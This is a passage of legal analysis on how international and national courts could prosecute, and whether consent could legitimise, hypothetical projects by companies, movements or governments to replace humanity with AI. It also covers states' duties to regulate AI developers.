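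Because AI companies recruit worldwide, nationality can give the ICC jurisdiction over some leaders of companies based outside its member states. Suppose the San Francisco company has an American chief executive and a British head of research. Britain is a member, so the ICC could try the head of research for a crime committed entirely in California, even an attempt in which nobody died. It could not try the chief executive on that basis. If everyone in charge of the Hangzhou company is a Chinese citizen, the prosecutor would have to rely on territorial jurisdiction.

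### Deaths in a member state

The main precedent on crimes that cross a border concerns the Rohingya. Myanmar is not a member of the ICC, but Bangladesh is, and hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled there. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2019), the pre-trial judges authorized an investigation into their deportation. They reasoned that deportation is complete only when the victims cross a border, so part of the crime happened in Bangladesh, even though the alleged coercion happened in Myanmar.

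The judges interpreted "conduct" in Article 12 to include any consequence that the definition of the crime requires. They gave the example of killing, which requires both an act and a death. If Project B's system runs on computers in California and kills people in Kenya and Japan, which are both ICC members, part of each killing takes place in a member state. The court would then have jurisdiction over those deaths, as it would if the system ran in Hangzhou. The case was about deportation, so the judges did not need the killing example to decide it. Still, it would be odd to treat a refugee's border crossing as part of a crime but not a victim's death.

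Effects that are not part of a crime's definition do not give the court territorial jurisdiction. The judges held that at least part of the criminal conduct must take place in a member state. They mentioned the effects doctrine, under which a state can punish conduct abroad because of what it causes at home, but did not rely on it. They traced the doctrine to a 1945 American case about an aluminium cartel and noted that it had developed mainly in competition law. If an AI system caused panic and unemployment in every member state, the court would not have territorial jurisdiction on that basis, because neither is an element of murder or extermination. It probably would if the system caused deaths in even one member state, because death is an element of both crimes.

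This rule makes it hard for the court to act early. If nobody has died, the prosecutor needs some other part of the conduct to have happened in a member state. It could be enough that the company trained the system in a Norwegian data centre, or that a member of Project A opened the container of virus at Frankfurt airport.

If everything happened in California, the ICC prosecutor could still argue for jurisdiction on the basis of national law. Germany, for example, treats an attempted crime as committed wherever the offender meant the result to occur, and the ICC judges presumed that member states had given the court the same territorial jurisdiction they have themselves. The defence would probably win, because an intended death has not yet happened anywhere. But the question remains unsettled, because the judges declined to set a general test for crimes that cross borders.

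The United States denies that the ICC can try US citizens without US consent. In EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller links this objection to the traditional principle that no state has to answer to an international tribunal it has not accepted. But an American who kills someone in Nairobi is subject to Kenyan law even if the United States objects, and Kenya can arguably let an international court exercise that power. Weller adds that states may already try foreigners for atrocities committed anywhere, so they should be able to pool that authority. He is less persuaded by the court's comparison of its founding to the United Nations', which he calls "somewhat daring". China has less reason to object to the territorial rule, because the judges listed China among the states that claim jurisdiction over crimes begun abroad and completed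 on their soil.

### Withdrawals and American sanctions

The ICC had 125 members in November 2026, according to Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026). Seven had recently announced that they were leaving: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad (Quell, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, 2026), and Nauru and Tajikistan (Reuters, *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*, 2026). Chad cited an American request to reconsider its membership, according to Quell.

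A withdrawal takes effect at least a year after the state gives notice. Tajikistan's takes effect on 20 November 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *Tajikistan* (2026). None of the seven withdrawing states is a major centre of AI development. A prosecutor could also establish territorial jurisdiction through deaths in any remaining member, so the withdrawals so far would make little difference to a case about deaths around the world.

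American sanctions would make more difference. On 9 October 2026 the United States blocked any assets the ICC has in American jurisdictions and gave American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." A case against an American developer would depend on technical evidence, much of it from American firms and researchers who might risk penalties for helping. A 2002 American law also forbids extraditing anyone from the United States to the ICC, and the court cannot hold a trial without the accused.

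The committee that represents the ICC's member states has called for the sanctions to be revoked immediately (ICC, *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*). But Mark Kersten, writing in Justice in Conflict, sees growing signs that members are preparing to change the Rome Statute to meet American demands. The United States wants an amendment that would bar the court from trying nationals of non-member states, wherever their crimes took place. Unless the Security Council referred the case, the court could then not try the San Francisco chief executive or anyone in charge in Hangzhou, even if their systems killed people in every member state. The amendment would not protect the British head of research, because the United Kingdom is a member. It would be hard to pass, because seven-eighths of the members, or 110 of 125, would have to ratify it.

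### Who can be a defendant

The ICC can try only human beings. At the Rome conference in 1998, France proposed letting the court try companies too, but delegates could not agree, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable. The judges therefore could not fine Project B's company or order it to switch the system off.

The AI system cannot be a defendant either. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) distinguishes crimes that people commit with AI from AI-caused harm that nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. Some scholars think such untraceable harm is the best argument for punishing AI itself. Coco agrees with the majority, who reject the idea because criminal liability requires a mental state such as intent, and punishment makes little sense for something that cannot suffer or feel guilt. The case against Project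 B's leaders does not depend on this debate, because they ran the system despite what they expected it to do.

Coco and others describe a more practical difficulty, the "problem of many hands". If 3,000 employees and several suppliers helped to build the system, most of them may have known too little to be guilty of any crime. But the written forecasts would at least help a prosecutor identify the leaders who knew.

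### American and Chinese courts

Courts in the developer's own country have an advantage over the ICC because the suspects, computers and police are nearby. The U.S. genocide statute, section 1091 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies if any part of the crime took place in the United States. It also applies to crimes committed entirely abroad if the suspect is an American national, a lawful permanent resident or a stateless person who usually lives in the United States, or is present there. The Congressional Research Service describes this as one of the broadest forms of extraterritorial jurisdiction in American law, though it still requires some connection with the country.

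The statute also punishes attempt and conspiracy in the same way as the completed crime. If two members of Project A agreed in Oregon to kill all Icelanders, a federal prosecutor could charge them before they bought any equipment. But the statute expressly requires specific intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and the U.S. Department of Justice notes that the intent must be to destroy at least a "substantial part" of the group. A plan to kill everyone would probably fall outside the statute for the same reasons as under the Genocide Convention, and so would Project B.

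Congress has not made crimes against humanity a federal offence, although Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill to do so in 2009. Prosecutors have sometimes used other charges for atrocities abroad. In 2008, for example, a Miami jury convicted the son of Liberia's former president Charles Taylor of torture. Project B has no such substitute charge, but federal law makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon or to conspire to do so, which would cover Project A's virus.

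China's criminal code has no separate offences of genocide or crimes against humanity. But Article 114 punishes anyone who endangers public security by spreading pathogens or using "other dangerous means", with three to ten years in prison even if no serious harm has resulted. Chinese courts have applied "other dangerous means" to widely varied conduct, including driving into crowds, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers launching a system expected to kill people. Chinese prosecutors may therefore be able to charge Project B earlier than prosecutors could under American federal law, if the authorities chose to.

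### Universal jurisdiction

As Weller points out in EJIL: Talk!, any state may try foreigners for genocide or crimes against humanity committed abroad. States use this power, called universal jurisdiction, to different extents. Canada can try a foreign suspect who later enters the country. Britain generally limits these prosecutions to its own nationals and residents, who would include the British head of research in San Francisco.

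German law goes further. Since 2002, Germany's code of international crimes has covered genocide and crimes against humanity that have no connection with Germany. The Islamic State member whom the Frankfurt court convicted over the Yazidi girl and her mother was an Iraqi who committed the crime in Iraq. Greek police arrested him on a German warrant.

A German court might also convict people whom the ICC would have to acquit. The code generally relies on ordinary German rules of intent, which also cover someone who foresees a result as possible and accepts it (*dolus eventualis*). In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of a man who had killed a motorist while racing another driver through central Berlin. He had not wanted the crash, but the judges agreed that he had foreseen a fatal collision and accepted it.

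By that standard, the company leader who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent and has written that the outcome is acceptable could well have the necessary intent. Even the leader who puts it at 10 per cent might. Germany also punishes an agreement to commit a serious crime, so a prosecutor could act before the launch. The biggest remaining problem would be proving that the company planned an attack directed against civilians.

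The German authorities would also have to arrest the suspects, because a trial requires the defendant's presence. Prosecutors may decline a case if the suspect is outside Germany and unlikely to come. China does not extradite its own citizens, and the American government could refuse to hand over an executive. A warrant might keep the company's leaders from travelling to countries such as France, but it would not shut down the company's computers.

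Powerful governments have also persuaded other countries to narrow such laws. Belgium repealed its very broad statute in 2003, after complaints against former American officials and a warning from the American defence secretary that NATO's headquarters might have to leave Brussels. Spain restricted its own law in 2014, soon after a judge had ordered the arrest of China's former president Jiang Zemin over alleged crimes in Tibet. Both episodes suggest that a small state might give up a prosecution to protect its relations with Washington or Beijing.

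### Charging the company

National courts can convict the company itself, which the ICC cannot do. In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to support Islamic State and agreed to penalties of about 778 million dollars. It had paid the group so that its factory in Syria could keep running. France's highest court has also refused to dismiss a charge that Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity.

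German law has no corporate criminal liability in the strict sense. A court can fine a company for a crime its managers committed, but the punitive part is normally limited to 10 million euros, a trivial sum for a leading AI developer. The company's profit from the offence is added to that. French judges can dissolve a company that its founders set up to commit crimes, or that its managers diverted to that end. Dissolution would be much more useful against Project B than a fine, if the order came before the launch and the company's computers were in France.

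### Which court could act in time

The ICC would probably be too slow to stop any of the projects. Myanmar's army began its largest operations against the Rohingya in August 2017. ICC judges authorized an investigation in November 2019, and the prosecutor did not apply for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing until 2024, according to Justice in Conflict. An AI system capable of ending humanity might do so much faster.

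The best courts to try Project A are those of the country where the laboratory is. In England or the United States, the police could make arrests for conspiracy or biological weapons offences without deciding whether humanity is a protected group. The ICC would matter mainly if the people behind the project worked in a country whose government would not or could not act. Even then, the court would need a link to a member state and someone willing to make the arrests.

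Which courts could try Project B depends heavily on where the company is. In San Francisco, prosecutors might have no suitable charge before the launch, because California, unlike many other American states, has no general offence of reckless endangerment. In Hangzhou, the authorities could use the public security offence. A German prosecutor has the most promising charge but would probably have to wait for one of the leaders to travel. These courts would have nothing to try in Project C unless the movement used force or deception, in which case the courts where its clinics operate could act first.

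Project D is the hardest to stop through criminal courts, because the ministers control the police who would have to arrest them. Foreign national courts are also limited by immunity. In 2002 the ICJ ruled that Belgium could not issue a warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, because serving foreign ministers are immune from prosecution in other countries. Heads of government have the same protection. *The Need for New U.S. Legislation* (2012) points out that international criminal treaties recognize no such immunity. The ICC could therefore issue a warrant for a serving prime minister. If the state were a member, the court could do so before anyone died, based on the prime minister's nationality alone. If the state were a non-member such as the United States or China, the court would normally have to wait for deaths in a member state, and other governments would probably do better to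 put pressure on the state itself.

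## Whether consent could make humanity's replacement lawful

Consent could not make it lawful to kill everyone. States cannot make genocide or crimes against humanity lawful by agreeing to them, a majority cannot vote away other people's right to life, and criminal law generally punishes a killer even if the victim consented. But these rules prohibit killing and coercion, not the end of the species as such. If people freely stop having children, as in Project C, their consent is a large part of why the project is lawful.

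### What states cannot agree to

States can normally permit each other to do otherwise unlawful things, such as flying military aircraft through their airspace. Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out the general rule that a state's valid consent removes the wrongfulness of another state's act, but only towards the consenting state. If every government except Bolivia's agreed to Project D, Bolivia could still complain.

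Some rules of international law bind states even if they agree otherwise. Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states as a whole accept as allowing no exceptions. An agreement like the one in 1713 that gave Britain the right to supply Spain's American colonies with enslaved Africans would have no legal force if two governments signed it today. Article 64 adds that an existing treaty becomes void if a new peremptory norm emerges that conflicts with it.

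The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) explains how to identify these norms and what follows from them. A norm needs the acceptance of "a very large and representative majority of States", but not of all of them, and a state cannot exempt itself by objecting persistently. An annex lists eight examples:

- the prohibition of aggression;
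- the prohibition of genocide;
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity;
- the basic rules of the law of war;
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid;
- the prohibition of slavery;
- the prohibition of torture;
- the right of self-determination.

Völkerrechtsblog's *One step forward two steps back* criticizes the International Law Commission for compiling this list from its own earlier work without applying the method it had just set out. The Commission acknowledges that it did this. The criticism matters more for borderline norms than for the prohibition of genocide, which the ICJ has itself described as peremptory. The UN General Assembly took note of the Commission's conclusions in 2023, but that does not make them binding.

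Under Article 26 of the 2001 articles, a state that breaches a peremptory norm cannot excuse the breach by pleading consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress or necessity. In 2015 an arbitration tribunal applied this rule to Zimbabwe, which had pleaded necessity in answer to a claim of racial discrimination. Project D's government therefore could not excuse a crime against humanity by arguing that a rival would otherwise have built the system first.

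Suppose 150 governments sign a treaty approving Project D. If the treaty accepts the population's death as the way to hand the world to AI, it endorses an attack on civilians and is void. Any harmless clauses on sharing electricity or research are void too, because under the Commission's conclusions, states cannot keep parts of a treaty that was void from the start.

A treaty that only funds the system, without mentioning the forecasts, is harder to challenge. Judges would try to interpret it consistently with peremptory norms, as the conclusions recommend, and would probably read it as not authorizing any killing. The treaty might then remain valid, but the government could not use it to justify the deaths.

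Under Article 53, states could in theory change the peremptory norm itself, but only through a later norm of the same rank. Nearly all states would have to accept that killing a civilian population is permissible and that no group of states may agree otherwise. There is no sign of this in state practice.

### Approval by the Security Council

A Security Council resolution might seem a better way to authorize Project D, because Article 103 of the United Nations Charter gives states' Charter obligations priority over their other treaty obligations. Those Charter obligations include carrying out the Council's binding decisions. Whether such a decision could also override a peremptory norm came up in 1993, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnia had appointed Elihu Lauterpacht, Hersch Lauterpacht's son, as a judge in the case.

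In September 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces could still get weapons from the Yugoslav army's stocks and from factories in Serbia, but the Bosnian government had no comparable source. In June 1993 six Council members voted to exempt Bosnia from the embargo and nine abstained, so the proposal failed. Bosnia asked the ICJ to declare that Bosnia must have the means to prevent genocide against its own people.

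In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht*, Lauterpacht reasoned that Article 103 of the UN Charter could not help the Security Council against a peremptory norm, because such norms rank above treaties. He thought that merely stating the opposite view, that a resolution could require states to take part in genocide, showed it was unacceptable. The arms embargo might have made member states unknowing supporters of genocide by leaving Bosnia's Muslims unable to defend themselves, though he did not suggest that the Council had intended this.

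He reasoned that, in strict logic, the embargo might have "ceased to be valid and binding" against Bosnia, which would have left states free to supply weapons but not obliged to. But it was debatable how far the embargo had contributed to the killing and whether a resolution automatically becomes void in such a case, so he favored the more cautious course of declaring the embargo's validity doubtful and asking the Council to reconsider it. The court's order did not include that declaration.

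The International Law Commission took a similar view of hierarchy in 2022. Under its conclusion 16, a binding resolution creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with a peremptory norm, and the commentary expressly applies this to Security Council resolutions. Three of the Council's five permanent members had expressed reservations about this. Britain said no state practice supported disobeying a resolution on this ground, Russia said the discussion had no basis in practice, and the United States warned against general pronouncements.

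If the Council ordered every country to send chips to Project D and acknowledged that the system was expected to kill everyone, the conflict would be much clearer than in Bosnia. Lauterpacht's reasoning would support a government that refused to send them. In practice, though, no court has a general power to annul Council resolutions. The Commission recommends that a state notify others of its objection and normally wait at least three months before acting. If another state disagrees and offers to go to the ICJ, the objecting state should hold off until the dispute is resolved. This procedure is not binding, and a government that expected the system to be running within weeks would have good reason not to follow it.

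### Majorities and the right to life

Project D's ministers could argue that their people chose this outcome. The right of self-determination is also on the Commission's list, and under Article 1 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, all peoples may "freely determine their political status". The ministers might say that if a people may join another state and so end its own independence, it may also choose to stop existing.

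The first difficulty is that one country's voters are a small fraction of the people who would die. If a country of 50 million held a referendum on replacing humanity, and 16 million of the 30 million who voted said yes, the yes voters would be 32 per cent of the country and 0.2 per cent of the world's eight billion people. Self-determination gives a people no authority over its neighbours. In 1998 Canada's Supreme Court advised that even a clear vote for independence would not let Quebec dictate the terms of secession to the rest of Canada, although those terms concerned matters far less serious than human extinction, such as borders and debts.

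Even if the system could kill only within the country's borders, the 14 million who voted no would still have a right to life, as would the 20 million who did not vote, many of them children. Article 6 of the Covenant protects every human being from being arbitrarily deprived of life, and governments may not suspend it even in a national emergency. Under Article 5, nothing in the Covenant gives a state or group a right to destroy the rights it contains, so the ministers could not use Article 1 to override Article 6. In its commentary, the Commission also rejects the idea that one peremptory norm can excuse the breach of another, giving the example that a genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide.

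The right to life could also cover a version of Project D that falls outside the definition of crimes against humanity. A prosecutor must prove a policy to attack civilians, but a state can arbitrarily deprive people of life without wanting them to die. The right to life is not on the Commission's list, but the list is not exhaustive. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, described the obligations in Article 6 as peremptory. If the Committee is right, even a treaty that did not mention an attack could not authorize the deaths.

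A vote would not protect the ministers or the company's executives from prosecution either. In 1945 the Nuremberg Charter made crimes against humanity punishable whether or not they violated the law of the country where they took place. That rule was necessary because much of the Nazi persecution of German Jews had been legal under German law.

### Consent to being killed

Even the consent of each victim would usually fail as a defence. In Germany in March 2001, Armin Meiwes killed Bernd Brandes, who had answered his internet advertisement and wanted to be killed and eaten. German law has a lesser offence of killing on request, with a maximum sentence of five years, but it applies only if the victim's earnest request led the killer to act. The courts found that Meiwes had acted for his own purposes. He first received eight and a half years for manslaughter, but the Federal Court of Justice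 ordered a new trial, and in 2006 a Frankfurt court convicted him of murder and sentenced him to life in prison.

A movement that recruited volunteers to die for AI succession would be in much the same position as Meiwes, because it would have wanted the deaths before anyone asked to die. Kenya's High Court was also not persuaded by the claim that the Shakahola victims had fasted voluntarily. The Rome Statute lists duress and self-defence as defences, but not the victim's consent.

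Assisted dying is the main exception to the rule that consent does not make killing lawful. Under Canada's Criminal Code, nobody may consent to their own death. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this rule and the ban on assisting suicide violated the constitution when they prevented a doctor from helping certain patients to die. The ruling covered competent adults who clearly consented and had a grievous and irremediable medical condition that caused intolerable suffering. Parliament changed the law the following year. The Netherlands and Belgium had allowed euthanasia under medical safeguards since 2002.

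Assisted-dying laws apply to an individual who is suffering and asks to die, and they require a doctor to assess both the suffering and the request. They offer no basis for killing healthy people, however many volunteer. A project to kill everyone also could not obtain unanimous consent, because about two billion people are under fifteen and cannot legally consent to their own deaths.

### Where no crime takes place

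Peremptory norms prohibit particular acts, and none of the eight on the Commission's list forbids letting humanity dwindle. Suppose forty governments sign a treaty to pay a generous pension to every citizen who remains childless and to replace retiring officials with AI systems. As long as people can refuse the pension and live as before, the treaty probably involves no genocide or crime against humanity, so the prohibition of those crimes does not make it void.

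Self-determination might be an obstacle to the other half of the treaty. If the governments irreversibly handed power to AI systems, later voters could not determine their political status. A court could reasonably find that this violated a peremptory norm, although no court appears to have considered such a case. But the argument concerns who governs, so it would not stop the payments for childlessness.

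A new peremptory norm could in principle protect the survival of the species, and under Article 64 of the Vienna Convention it would end any treaty that conflicted with it. The International Law Commission has looked beyond crimes against people before, and in 1976 it treated rules against massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as peremptory. However, states have not accepted a duty to preserve humanity, and such a duty would be hard to reconcile with reproductive freedom. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women gives women and men equal rights to decide freely how many children to have. A narrower norm against organized campaigns to end humanity would put less pressure on couples, but it would still restrict advocacy and donations.

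### Whether people not yet born can object

Project C does not require the consent of the people who would otherwise have been born later. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023), adopted by a group of experts in February 2023, are the main attempt to give future people a place in human rights law. The Principles state that human rights treaties contain no time limit and that states already have obligations to later generations. The violations they list include entering agreements that undermine future people's rights and developing AI systems that threaten those rights. They would give future generations representatives in political decisions and standing in court, and would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed with a dangerous activity.

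The Maastricht Principles are not a treaty. Fifty-eight experts endorsed them in a personal capacity, including Navanethem Pillay, who presided over the Rwandan Media trial. Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their later *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* that international law has no authoritative definition of future generations.

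The Principles are difficult to use against extinction because they define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". If Project C succeeds, the people it prevented will never exist, so on a literal reading they have no rights that the movement could violate.

The commentary deals with a related puzzle, the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Today's policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which individuals are born, so it is hard to say that a policy has harmed someone who would not otherwise have existed. Basson and colleagues reply that duties can be owed to a class of people without knowing who will belong to it, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. This reply works well for pollution, because Mumbai will presumably have residents then, but it fails for a policy of leaving Mumbai with no residents,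 because the class would be empty.

A lawyer could answer that when the case begins, it is still undecided whether there will be residents in 2180. If the judge stops the project, there will be, and the case will have protected their interests. The argument is somewhat circular, because the claimants exist only if they win. It also applies too broadly, since every couple who decide against having a child could then face a claim on behalf of that child.

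The Principles would be more useful to people born during the decline. A girl born in 2070 to parents who refused the movement's money might grow up with no school nearby, too few doctors, and institutions that no human can run. She falls within the definition, and a representative could argue today that the state must protect her. Such a claim could require the movement to leave the last generations a society in which they could live decently, but it would not require further generations to exist.

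*Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance* connects judges' growing openness to such claims with climate change, but courts differ on who may bring them. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ordered parliament to improve its climate law, but it based the claim on the freedoms of people already alive and said that unborn generations do not yet hold fundamental rights. A living child would therefore be the safest claimant against Project C.

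### Humankind as something treaties protect

Another approach treats humankind itself as what the law protects, which avoids the search for a claimant. *Crimes Against Humanity and the Unity of Humankind* (Bergsmo, Aksenova and colleagues, TOAEP, 2026) traces this idea through existing treaties. A 1954 convention describes cultural property as part of the heritage "of all mankind", the 1967 Outer Space Treaty calls space exploration the province of all mankind, and the 1982 law of the sea convention makes the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The paper keeps co-author David Luban's distinction between humanness and humankind, and argues that humankind is also more than the community of states.

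If humankind's interests are not simply the combined interests of governments, then governments may be more like trustees than owners, and even a unanimous treaty to replace humanity could exceed their authority. But Bergsmo and colleagues also observe that governments control how international law is made and have not regarded humankind as one of its subjects. The Commission's 2022 conclusions reflect this, since under them only states' acceptance can create a peremptory norm.

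The treaty language also offers limited support, because it mostly concerns how states should share or preserve something for humankind's benefit and assumes that humankind will be there to enjoy it. A grandfather who leaves a house in trust for his descendants assumes that he will have some, but the trust does not oblige his children to become parents. Judges could still use such language to interpret an unclear treaty in a way that favours humanity's continued existence. Using it to prohibit Project C would be much harder, and the ban on analogy would prevent a criminal court from using it to create an offence.

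### Consent in the four projects

The members of Project A can consent only to their own deaths. In Project B, a customer who clicks "I agree" accepts the terms of a product, and no court would read that as permission to kill the customer or anyone else. The vote in Project D might show that the government had public support, but it would not excuse the killing.

Project C depends on consent that people can withdraw. Suppose a woman takes the movement's money at 22 and wants a child at 35. Her earlier choice remains voluntary if she can return the money or keep it. But if the contract lets the movement seize her home when she becomes pregnant, the agreement starts to function as a coercive measure to prevent births, and her signature from thirteen years earlier would be a weak defense.

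## What states must do about AI developers on their territory

Human rights law and the rules on cross-border harm probably already require states to regulate AI developers whose systems could kill large numbers of people. The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, but a state breaches that obligation only when genocide or a related crime begins. The obligation probably doesn't apply to a plan that singles out no protected group.

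### Serbia and the Srebrenica massacre

Soldiers from the army of the Republika Srpska, a self-declared Serb state within Bosnia, carried out the Srebrenica massacre in July 1995. The International Court of Justice found that Serbia gave the Republika Srpska considerable military and financial support, and that withdrawing that support would have greatly limited what the Bosnian Serbs could do. Bosnia argued that Serbia had therefore committed genocide itself.

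The judges rejected that claim in February 2007 by thirteen votes to two. They found that the Bosnian Serb army was not part of the Serbian state, and that Bosnia had not shown that Serbia directed or effectively controlled the killings. They also found that Serbia was not complicit. The International Court of Justice (2007) explained that a state is complicit only if it helps the killers while knowing that genocide is imminent or under way, and Bosnia had not shown that anyone told the Serbian authorities of the decision to kill Srebrenica's men.

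The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had also failed to cooperate fully with the Yugoslavia tribunal, according to the court's press release *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007).

The finding on prevention depended on what Serbia could have done and what it should have known. No other state had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serbs. On 14 July 1995, with the killings under way, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, went to Belgrade and pressed President Slobodan Milošević to let aid workers reach the people of Srebrenica. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević said he had warned Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so. The judges concluded that the danger must have been clear, and Serbia could not point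 to anything it had done to avert it.

### What due diligence means

Under paragraph 430 of the judgment, a state must use "all means reasonably available" to it to prevent genocide, but it does not have to succeed. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who may commit the crime. Judges consider how far the state is from the events, how close its political and other links to those people are, and what it may lawfully do.

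The government of the country where an AI developer works has about as much influence over the developer as any state could have. It can inspect the company's computers, require a licence, cut off the electricity and arrest the directors. The Netherlands, home to the main manufacturer of advanced chip-making machines, has less influence over a developer in San Francisco. It can refuse export licences, but it can't send police to California. The duty to prevent genocide still applies to the Netherlands, because the International Court of Justice held that it has no territorial limit on its face.

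A state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. The judges pointed out that several states acting together might succeed where one could not. If a government has done nothing, the excuse that a rival would otherwise build the system fails here too, because it only concerns whether restraint would work.

The likelihood of success does affect compensation. Bosnia received none for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because it had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia would have succeeded if it had tried.

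A state must act once it learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. It does not need to be certain, which is why Serbia could be responsible for failing to prevent the genocide without being complicit in it.

### A duty that cannot be broken in time

Under paragraph 431, a state must act as soon as it knows of the risk, but it breaches this duty only when someone begins to commit genocide or another act listed in Article III of the Convention, such as conspiracy or attempt. If none of these acts takes place, a state that did nothing "cannot be held responsible a posteriori" (afterwards).

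This rule works tolerably well for massacres, because other states and judges survive to deal with the breach. But it would never lead to a finding of responsibility against a government that risked everyone's lives. Suppose a government lets a company run a system with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and assume for now that this would be genocide. If people survive, the government has not breached its duty to prevent genocide. If they don't, it has breached the duty, but there is no state left to complain and no court to hear the complaint.

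The rule is less of a problem if the killing is slow. If a system took two years to kill everyone, the breach would begin with the first deaths, and other governments could act on it while they still existed. Conspiracy could also make the breach begin earlier. If members of Project A agreed in Norway to kill all Icelanders and the Norwegian police knowingly ignored them, Iceland could argue that Norway was in breach from the time of the agreement. Norway would reply that, under the same paragraph, a state is responsible "only if genocide was actually committed". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the court did not need to do so for Srebrenica.

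Provisional measures are the best way around the difficulty, because the judges can order them before anyone has proved a breach. The applicant has to show that the rights it claims are plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. According to the IIMM's *ICJ* page on the Myanmar case, The Gambia sued on 11 November 2019, and on 23 January 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to take "all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts. The order took about ten weeks, compared with seven years for the final judgment.

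These orders are binding, and the judges found in 2026 that Myanmar had violated the part about preserving evidence. But by January 2020 Myanmar's army had already killed thousands of Rohingya. A state seeking an order about an AI system that had harmed nobody would have much less evidence to offer, and ten weeks might be too long to wait.

### Prevention and standing in the Myanmar case

The judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* covers prevention in paragraphs 471 to 488. Myanmar had failed to restrain civilians on its own territory who joined the attacks, unlike Serbia, which had failed to restrain a foreign army. The judges found this breach by nine votes to six, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The vote on genocide itself was the same, which is unsurprising because a judge who was not convinced that genocide had taken place could hardly find that Myanmar had failed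 to prevent it.

This is closer to the position of a government with an AI developer on its territory, because the government must restrain private persons within reach of its own police. However, Myanmar's soldiers were committing genocide alongside those civilians, so the case offers little guidance on what a government must do when a private company acts alone.

The Myanmar case also settled that a state can sue over genocide without being directly affected by it. The Gambia, a small West African country, is far from Myanmar and was not directly affected by the violence (Courthouse News, 2026), and Myanmar objected that it had no standing. In July 2022 the International Court of Justice rejected the objection because every party to the Convention has a common interest in preventing and punishing genocide. In 2026 the Court considered whether The Gambia could also ask for remedies (paragraphs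 581 to 590), and then ordered Myanmar to compensate the Rohingya.

A Pacific island state could therefore sue Britain over a developer in London without showing that it was in more danger than anyone else. It could not sue the United States or China under Article IX of the Genocide Convention without their consent, because both joined the Convention with reservations to that article. In 1999 the ICJ relied on the American reservation when it dismissed Yugoslavia's case against the United States over NATO's bombing campaign.

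### If the plan is not genocide

All of this assumes that the threatened crime is genocide. If humanity as a whole is not a protected group, a state that ignores a plan to kill everyone does not breach its duty to prevent genocide, however foreseeable the deaths were. Project B would fall outside the duty even if humanity were a protected group, because its leaders lack specific intent. The government could believe the company's forecasts and do nothing without breaching this part of the Convention.

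A government might still have to investigate Project A under the Convention, because it can't know in advance whether the plan includes a stage aimed at one people. The duty arises when there is a serious risk of genocide, and a group stockpiling a lethal virus and discussing where to begin could well pose that risk. But a state that investigated and found no such stage would have no further duty to prevent genocide.

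No treaty in force requires states to prevent crimes against humanity in general, although the draft convention would. In 2007 the ICJ expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to stop private persons from violating basic rules of international law (paragraph 429).

A more specific rule applies to Project A. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit private groups from making or acquiring biological weapons. A state without such a law is already in breach, even if no one on its territory has tried to make such weapons. No comparable rule exists for AI systems.

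### Protecting life from private companies

Human rights law protects people regardless of which group they belong to. The right to life in Article 6 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also obliges states to protect people from one another. In its General Comment 36 of 2018, the Human Rights Committee explained that states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life from private persons and companies, by taking reasonable measures that do not place disproportionate burdens on the states themselves.

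The Committee added that a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies, which is the most important difference from the duty to prevent genocide. A government that let a company run a system with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone could be in breach on the day of the launch, or earlier if it had ignored clear warnings.

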